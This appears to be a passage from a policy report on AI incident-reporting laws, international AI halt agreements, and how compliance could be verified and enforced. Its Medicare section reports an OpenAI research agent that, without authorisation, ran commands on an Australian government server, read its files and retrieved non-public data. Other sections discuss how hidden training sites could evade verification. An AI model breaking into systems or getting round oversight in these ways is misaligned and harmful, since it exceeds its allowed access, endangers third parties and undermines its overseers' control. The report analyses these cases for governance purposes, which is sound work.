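The code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act's duty to report still applies to Meta.

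California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring regular disclosure of what happens before release. However, the company writes the summary, and the state has no matching right to the evidence behind it.

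The developer also decides whether it has anything to report. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Hochul's office. The version that New York's legislature first passed was stricter, because the clock would also have started once the developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The EU code similarly counts a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

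The difference matters most in unclear cases. If the reporting deadline starts only when a company concludes that its agent's conduct meets the definition, the company could spend six weeks deciding and still report on time. California partly addresses this by letting the public report incidents to the same office and by protecting certain employees who raise concerns, but neither measure helps if nobody has looked at the logs.

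### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long notice can take when no rule clearly requires it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released through parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Services Australia statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal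 Access* (2026).

The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had kept access to the server.

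Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past activity that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell anyone in Australia until 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

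*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

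### Would any existing duty have forced earlier notice?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach. The breach hurt nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so it fits none of SB 53's four categories. New York's law uses the same definition and had not yet taken effect. The EU code might have counted the breach as a cyberattack, but the model was a research version that OpenAI had not put on the market. Australia's rules on cyber incidents and data breaches mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data are affected. That organisation was Services Australia, which did not know about the breach.

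Even if the laws had covered the breach, they would have helped less than their deadlines suggest. Counting from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI knew, the reports would have been due as follows:

| Deadline | Report due | Days before the actual email | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 | New York |
| 5 days (EU code) | 17 August | 24 | European Commission |
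| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 | California |

None of these reports would have gone to Australia. An official in Sacramento or Brussels might have passed the information on, but the incident-reporting rules do not give the foreign victim a right to it.

A shorter deadline would also have left most of the delay in place. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI documented what had happened, and a deadline that counts from discovery does not cover that time. A duty to check the logs of agents with internet access, perhaps weekly, would have helped more. So would a duty to keep the logs, since a company that deleted them after 30 days might never have found the breach.

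Australia lost time as well. Staff have to pick out a notice sent to a general inbox from all the tips sent by the public, so a reporting law needs to provide a contact point staffed around the clock. The developer should also have to tell the affected organisation directly, so that it can fix the vulnerability while officials are still assessing the incident.

### What the nuclear notification treaty requires

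Governments have written rules before for incidents that cross borders, as the Medicare breach did. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The trigger in Article 1 has three parts. An accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The accident must also have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across borders that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The trigger can therefore be met before any release or harm occurs.

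Article 2 requires the state to notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", giving the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The state must then promptly provide the further information listed in Article 5, including the known or assumed cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. It sends what it has and adds to it later, so it cannot cite an unfinished investigation as a reason not to report.

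The convention has weaknesses that an AI treaty could easily copy. It does not define "radiological safety significance", and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets that threshold. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about it, but none acknowledged a release. Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, and probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, in a 2019 paper in *PNAS*. Russia denied this. Since the levels that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

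The stations detected the ruthenium because fallout drifts across borders whether or not anyone reports it, so a government that hides a serious accident is likely to be found out. A break-in by an AI agent may leave no sign of who was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, could not at first identify its attacker. An AI treaty would therefore depend much more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does.

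### What the health rules add

The International Health Regulations, which took effect in a thoroughly revised form in 2007 and have been amended since, deal better with events that nobody can list in advance. The older rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS, a new disease, in 2002. The current rules name four diseases that a state must always report, including smallpox and SARS. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

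- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. National authorities have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events, while the AI laws set no equivalent deadline for assessment.

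The WHO can also act on reports from other sources. If it asks a government to verify one, the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak this way, without waiting for a formal notification. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow.

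Governments that report quickly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but could not prevent the bans. Similarly, if the first country to report an AI incident had to halt its leading model while its rivals continued, the next country would have a reason to report late.

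The four questions would suit AI fairly well. A treaty could ask whether an incident had a serious effect, whether the developer had expected it, whether it reached systems in another country, and whether other developers' models might do the same. The Medicare breach had only minor direct effects, but it was unexpected and crossed a border, so two answers would have been yes. If an AI agent deleted its own operator's files by mistake, probably at most one answer would be yes. Officials could still disagree over what counts as serious, but in most cases they would not need to settle that.

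### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Global Times (2026) reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* that the Chinese commerce ministry called the AI talks at that round of trade negotiations the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations.

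The official text is very short. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records that the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used almost the same words but referred to "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.

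Neither statement specifies a trigger, a deadline or the information that a warning should contain. The original American proposal came closest to a trigger, covering incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). That would be a poor test for loss of control. Officials might well decide that the Medicare breach did not threaten any country's national security, even though another country would want to know that a widely used kind of agent had started breaking into government websites.

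*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November AI talks between China and the US should settle. The two sides needed to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what would follow if one side failed to report. These are the right gaps to fill, and it is encouraging that an account so close to the state calls for more than a verbal promise.

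There is little sign that these gaps were filled in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents. He also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

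Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither government seems to have published them. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the US-China AI dialogue as scheduled for that month. No published outcome appears to have followed.

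The channel may still prove useful. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in effect for building the routine before an emergency, and officials who already know whom to call will lose less time when one occurs. But the channel creates no duty to disclose, because each government can decide case by case whether to use it. It also covers only two countries. Under the nuclear convention's approach, a state must notify any state that an accident may affect, which in the Medicare case would have been Australia.

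### Objections to handing over data

Developers reasonably object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and a regulator's staff may later work for a competitor. Other industries share their secrets with the regulator but not the public. Drug companies, for example, submit confidential manufacturing details to get a medicine approved. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect. A similar promise would answer much of the objection within one country. The same promise would be less convincing from an international body whose members include the developer's main rivals, so such a body should normally get findings and not methods.

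The weights need stricter protection, because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Each copy that a developer sends to a regulator is another that could be stolen. Inspectors can avoid this risk by examining the model on the developer's computers, with both the developer and the regulator supervising. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version involved in an incident, or inspectors might test a repaired one instead.

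Some reports could spread dangerous knowledge even if they contain no trade secrets. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen, or of how to break into a government server, would help someone who wanted to do the same. OpenAI handled this fairly well in its email to Services Australia, which outlined the weakness and offered supporting evidence at a briefing. But sending even the outline to an inbox for public tips was a risk, which is another reason to have a secure contact point.

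The self-incrimination objection is weaker for companies than for people. In the United States, companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, but their employees do. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the Commission can demand existing documents from a company but cannot force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. A disclosure law can respect this distinction by requiring logs, test results and a factual timeline, and leaving questions of fault for later.

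The most serious objection to strict duties is that they could discourage developers from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of old records. If each discovery could have led to a penalty or a halt, its lawyers might have advised against the review.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover an incident it has not reported, and that the penalty would then be $100 million. The expected penalty is $10 million, so on financial grounds alone the developer will search its logs only if it expects reporting the results to cost less than that. A confidential report of a near miss might take some staff time, but a 90-day halt of a leading model would cost far more than $10 million. If the law punishes only incidents that the company knew about, a developer that never searches faces no penalty.

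### Staged access, redaction and protected reports

A law can reduce most of these problems by releasing data in stages, with the most sensitive material going to the fewest people. One possible arrangement would be:

| Deadline | What the developer provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after a reasonable suspicion | What happened, which systems it affected and whether it is continuing | Oversight body, the affected organisation and its government |
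| 72 hours | Relevant logs, model version and test results | Named staff at the national oversight body |
| Two weeks | Training records, internal assessments and supervised use of the model | Vetted inspectors on the developer's premises |
| 90 days | An account of the incident and its causes | The public, with limited redactions |

Under this arrangement, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The first notice would contain almost nothing a competitor could use. A developer cannot establish much in a day, so the notice would be wrong fairly often, and the law should let companies correct it without penalty.

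Redactions should apply only to the version the public sees, and the oversight body should get the full version. SB 53 allows developers to remove material from the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These limits are sensible, but the developer still decides what to remove. After Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, METR could only tell readers that the evidence had been redacted. A law could let the developer propose redactions and the oversight body decide on them. Each redaction could also expire after a year or two unless the developer showed that the information was still sensitive, since a training method that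 is secret today may be common knowledge by then.

Reports made in good faith need some protection from punishment. Under the 2022 US law on cyber incidents, regulators may not take enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely through a required report, and the report itself is not admissible in court. Regulators can still act on evidence they obtain in other ways. The protection for near-miss reports in American aviation is narrower. It covers only reports made within ten days and excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations.

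An AI law could combine these approaches by protecting developers that report promptly and punishing those that conceal incidents or fail to monitor for them. The developer in the calculation would then risk punishment if it didn't search its logs, and gain some protection if it did. But the law could not protect a developer from a halt, because a model that has escaped its operators' control is just as dangerous when its developer reports it honestly. Developers will therefore still have much to lose by reporting serious incidents, and an oversight body should expect some to report late or describe a serious incident as a minor one.

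## Checking that a rival has halted

A government may be as reluctant as a developer to report a warning sign, so a country that halts its own companies will want evidence that its rival's companies have stopped too. The agreement Wagman proposes depends on such evidence rather than on trust. Each side would have to check both that the trigger was met and that the work stopped.

### Was the trigger really met?

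A government could lie about whether a trigger had been met. It might deny that a model had failed a test so that its companies could keep working. If a trigger in one country halted work in both, it might also invent a warning sign to stop its rival while its own companies kept working in secret. The other side would therefore want to run its own tests on the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the main difficulties: inspectors must know they are testing the model the developer actually uses, the process must be secure for both sides, and the test must be effective. One partial solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced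 state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the protection does not yet extend to work spread over many AI chips, such as frontier training.

Even a genuine test of the right model may be inconclusive. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what it meant. Those researchers were cooperating, whereas American and Chinese officials would each have a national interest in a particular answer. The officials would have less to argue about if the trigger were based on the size of a training run.

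### What kinds of work are easiest to check

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much power. A company's internal use of a model is much harder to detect, because a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one where copies of the same model write code for its successor. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

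A halt to training is easier to check than a halt to AI research, partly for technical reasons. With the methods of 2025, training moves far more data between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could connect groups of chips with slow cables that let them serve customers but not train a large model together. This method can't distinguish a model serving customers from one doing AI research, so someone would have to read what the model was producing. Research by people is even harder to check because some of it needs hardly any chips.

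Narrow halts disrupt developers least, but they are also the hardest for a rival to check. If everything in a data centre must stop, inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this kind of full shutdown wherever nobody can verify how the chips are being used. If only one model must stop, as in the invented clause, inspectors have to know which model each chip is running.

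### Chip registers and supply chains

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at making separate sites work as one. The supply chain makes tracking feasible. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

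Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of every large group of chips under the draft, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records to look for undeclared chips.

A register would miss chips that never passed through those records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips into China, which also has a growing chip industry. Ansari rates registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science. They would have to exist before any trigger was met, since a 90-day halt would end before the first register was due.

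### Declared data centres, power and satellites

Inspectors can check a declared data centre's reported size against its power supply, its waste heat and satellite images of the site. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of about that size. They also propose inspecting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

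These methods are available now, but they work less well on smaller sites and reveal little about what the chips are doing. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often relying on it would mislead inspectors. Software that combines power use with other signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody tried to disguise the training. Power readings are therefore better evidence of a complete shutdown, when consumption should fall sharply, than of a halt to one model.

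### Inspectors on site

Inspectors at a declared site can count and seal the chips, install cameras and rerun a sample of past work to see whether the operator described it honestly. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. However, inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about, and occasional visits leave long gaps between inspections.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes closing those gaps with "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and be allowed to read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Of the methods discussed here, this one probably offers the best view of research and internal use at a known company.

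It is also the hardest to imagine either government accepting. In June, the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, and under this plan it would have to let Chinese inspectors read the code used to build those models' successors. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true of some, but inspectors would receive nearly everything in an organised form, without the effort that spying takes. The country in the lead would also reveal more than it learned.

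### Mechanisms built into chips

Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. A chip could show where it is, though not what it is doing, by answering a coded signal from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of servers for this would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

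Other proposed mechanisms would count a chip's operations or switch it off unless the authorities renewed its licence. These would be more useful for checking a halt, but they still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, which means the early 2030s at best. But Scher and colleagues think adding such mechanisms to existing chips could take one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

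Neither government is likely to trust a device that the other designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore discusses how to develop verification tools that both sides can trust. Ansari suggests aiming for devices that reveal tampering, because a device that a state can physically access for years probably can't be made tamper-proof.

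### Interviews and whistleblowers

Researchers can disclose secret projects or forbidden research that inspecting machines cannot uncover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview such researchers and monitor where they work. It would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

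None of this requires new technology. But the draft allows the researcher's own government to supervise an interview, which would discourage anyone from admitting to a state project. A government could also choose a small, loyal team and keep its members' families close. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a project that employs hundreds of people for years than one that breaks a 90-day halt, because more people could talk and they have longer to do it.

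### Sixteen chips outside the monitored sites

Every register needs a lower limit, or inspectors would have to track ordinary computers. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets it at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone may keep that many outside monitored sites. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, then 16 chips perform

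16 × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

They would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Either way, a single small site could break the approval rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

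Several hidden sites working together would be faster. If they lost no time in coordinating, the figures would be:

| Hidden 16-chip sites | Chips in total | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 4 | 64 | 1 year | 100 years |
| 50 | 800 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |

Real sites would lose a good deal of time. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, allows for these losses and estimates that within two years a few hidden sites could pass 10²⁴ FLOP, dozens could pass 10²⁵ and thousands could pass 10²⁶. The larger figures are extrapolations, since the largest published distributed run that Rahman discusses used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Today's largest training runs use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, so small hidden sites threaten a strict cap like the draft's much more than they threaten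 a halt at the frontier.

A medium-sized secret site may be the greater danger. A government that hid 1,000 chips in one military building could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight months without having to coordinate distant sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers several responses to hidden sites, including limiting the memory of unmonitored chips and allowing fewer of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues already counts memory as well as speed. Allowing fewer unmonitored chips would mean inspectors had to visit more businesses and universities. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, but a competent adversary might disguise it. Rahman places more weight on chip registers, memory limits, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

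### What embedded evaluators can settle

In autumn 2026, some American companies began voluntarily admitting outside evaluators. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto them. In the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic's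 other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

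These arrangements could show the American public whether a company is following its own safety policy, but they would do much less to reassure the Chinese government. The companies chose the evaluators, can end the arrangements, and can withhold the details of computing power and training that a rival would most want to see. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the company, for example by not owning its shares, but Chinese officials would also want them to be independent of the US government. An evaluator at Anthropic cannot see whether the US government is training a model somewhere else, and none of these agreements gives anyone access to a Chinese company.

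Evaluators are learning which records matter and how a company might mislead them, and a treaty could draw on that experience. The draft by Scher and colleagues would place auditors from both countries inside selected high-risk organisations. They would answer to governments, so a company could not remove them by ending a contract.

### Lessons from chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how states can check undeclared sites. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, but if one party suspects a violation elsewhere, it can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory.

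The accused state cannot refuse an inspection, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they may stay for up to 84 hours. Under a procedure called managed access, the state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

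Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on this system. Theirs would be faster, with access within 24 hours, but considerably weaker. A country would face no more than 20 inspections a year, and each would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other side would still not know what was in the building. The convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would be much stronger if both countries could accept it.

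A halt in AI training would be harder to verify than a halt in chemical weapons production. Chemical production can leave traces that inspectors detect long afterwards, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and encrypt or move the model. A challenge inspection would therefore be good at finding undeclared chips but poor at establishing how they had been used. Managed access would make this worse, because the inspected site could hide most of the evidence by logging off its computers. Lawful work also uses the same AI chips as forbidden work, whereas a warehouse full of nerve agent has no lawful purpose.

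Governments have also been reluctant to use the procedure. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Requesting one amounts to an accusation, which is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI agreement could avoid this problem with an annual quota of short-notice inspections that require no accusation. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

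### Does verification have to catch every violation?

Sceptics think a determined state would defeat these checks. As AI Frontiers summarises their case, governments would reject any monitoring that exposed their secrets, and the technology that could protect those secrets is not yet robust. A state could also feed the monitoring system false information, and solving these problems might take years.

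Sceptics also point to better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in four years 16 hidden chips could do in about 18 days what would now take them four years. *The Closing Window* points out that training limits work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and while models below the limit remain harmless. Better algorithms could undermine both conditions, and a ban on research into them would be the hardest part of an agreement to check. This is a strong objection to a halt lasting decades, but a weaker one to a halt of a few months.

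The usual reply is that verification only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose each hidden 16-chip site has a 2% chance of exposure in any year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four site-years, whether one site works for four years or four sites work for one. Larger runs need more site-years, so they carry more risk:

| Size of the secret run | Site-years needed | Chance of exposure |
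|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 | 55% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 400 | More than 99.9% |

Whether this deters a government depends on what it would gain. In the earlier example, a state valued joint restraint at 3 and a lead at 4. If exposure would restart a race that the state values at 0, and *d* is the chance of exposure, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 3 when *d* is above 25%. The state would avoid a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP but might risk one of 10²⁴, which today would give it no lead. But after four years of better algorithms, the smaller run would match one of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP now, and an 8% chance of exposure would no longer be enough to deter the state.

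The calculation assumes that sites are exposed independently, which makes detection look easier than it might be. A state could put all its chips in one well-guarded place and threaten anyone who talked. The value of detection also depends on the penalty for cheating, since a government that expected no penalty might not care about being caught.

Secret sites mainly threaten long halts, because a government that had not already prepared one could hardly build it and train a frontier model there within 90 days. During a short halt, a company is more likely to cheat by continuing to use the halted model in its own declared data centre. Satellites and chip registers would not reveal that, so the other side would need people inside the data centre who could read the logs.

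## Making the obligations enforceable

Inspectors inside a data centre can find out that a company ignored a halt, but the company also has to lose something when they do. Wagman wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly, that compliance becomes strategically rational", as Wagman puts it. As a rough rule, cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

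### What would deter a company, and what would deter a state

Suppose a regulator halts a company's best model for 90 days, and secretly using the model for research during the halt would be worth €2 billion to the company. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed €8 billion to deter this. For a company with €50 billion in yearly revenue, that is 16% of revenue.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the cap is €1.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so even certain detection would not deter it. If log checks and whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 80%, the EU could deter the company by raising the cap to just over €2.5 billion, or 5% of turnover. California would have to raise its cap far more, because SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million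 per violation, about ten minutes of this company's revenue.

A government might gain far more from cheating. Suppose it thinks a secret project has a 20% chance of giving it a lead that no rival could overcome, and it values that lead at $50 trillion. The expected gain is $10 trillion. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 trillion to deter it. That is roughly China's yearly economic output, and no plausible sanctions would cost that much. A government that won such a lead might also never pay the penalty, since nobody could force it to.

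Detection deters a state much better if it also ends the project, because the state then gains only if it escapes notice:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the project continues | Penalty needed if detection ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 80% | $12.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 95% | $10.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

All these figures are illustrative, and they depend heavily on what the government believes. A government that expected to lose control of whatever it built would value a lead much less. But one confident in its engineers would be very hard to deter by punishment alone, so the more drastic proposals aim to stop the project itself.

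### Stopping a company within hours

The quickest way to enforce a halt is to cut off the developer's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so an authority could order the supplier to disconnect the machines running the model. The developer would not have to cooperate, but the supplier would have to know which machines to disconnect. This would work less well against Google, which runs its models in its own data centres. Suspending a licence can be almost as fast, as the Commerce Department's order in June showed, but it relies on the developer to switch the model off.

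Court orders can also work quickly. In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side, and can fine or jail people who defy it. A statute could help by specifying what the authority has to prove. Otherwise, the hearing could turn into a long argument about whether the model is dangerous.

Ordinary fines are too slow to stop a developer within hours, because it may appeal for years. A daily fine could start at once. In the example, secret use of the model is worth about €22 million a day, so the daily fine would have to exceed that to make the company stop once the regulator found out.

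Personal liability gives executives a reason to obey that a company fine may not, because shareholders bear the fine but the executives themselves would go to prison. US law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. An AI law could require an executive to certify within 24 hours that a halt had taken effect. A trial would come much too late to stop the model, but the threat of one would give the executive a strong reason to check that the halt had happened before signing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each state to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it, and cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for imprisonment.

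Whistleblower protection raises the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter violations. The draft would make contracts that forbid employees to report violations unenforceable and would extend protection to suppliers, contractors and relatives. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the larger penalties it collects. They note that governments might see such payments as bribing their citizens to betray them. That problem would not arise if a government paid its own citizens to report a domestic company.

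### Trade measures and the ozone treaty

A state that breaks an agreement could lose the benefits of membership. MIRI suggests attracting countries by offering access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work, and by giving poorer members technical help. Losing these benefits would hurt a country with few chips of its own, but would matter much less to the United States or China, which would supply most of them.

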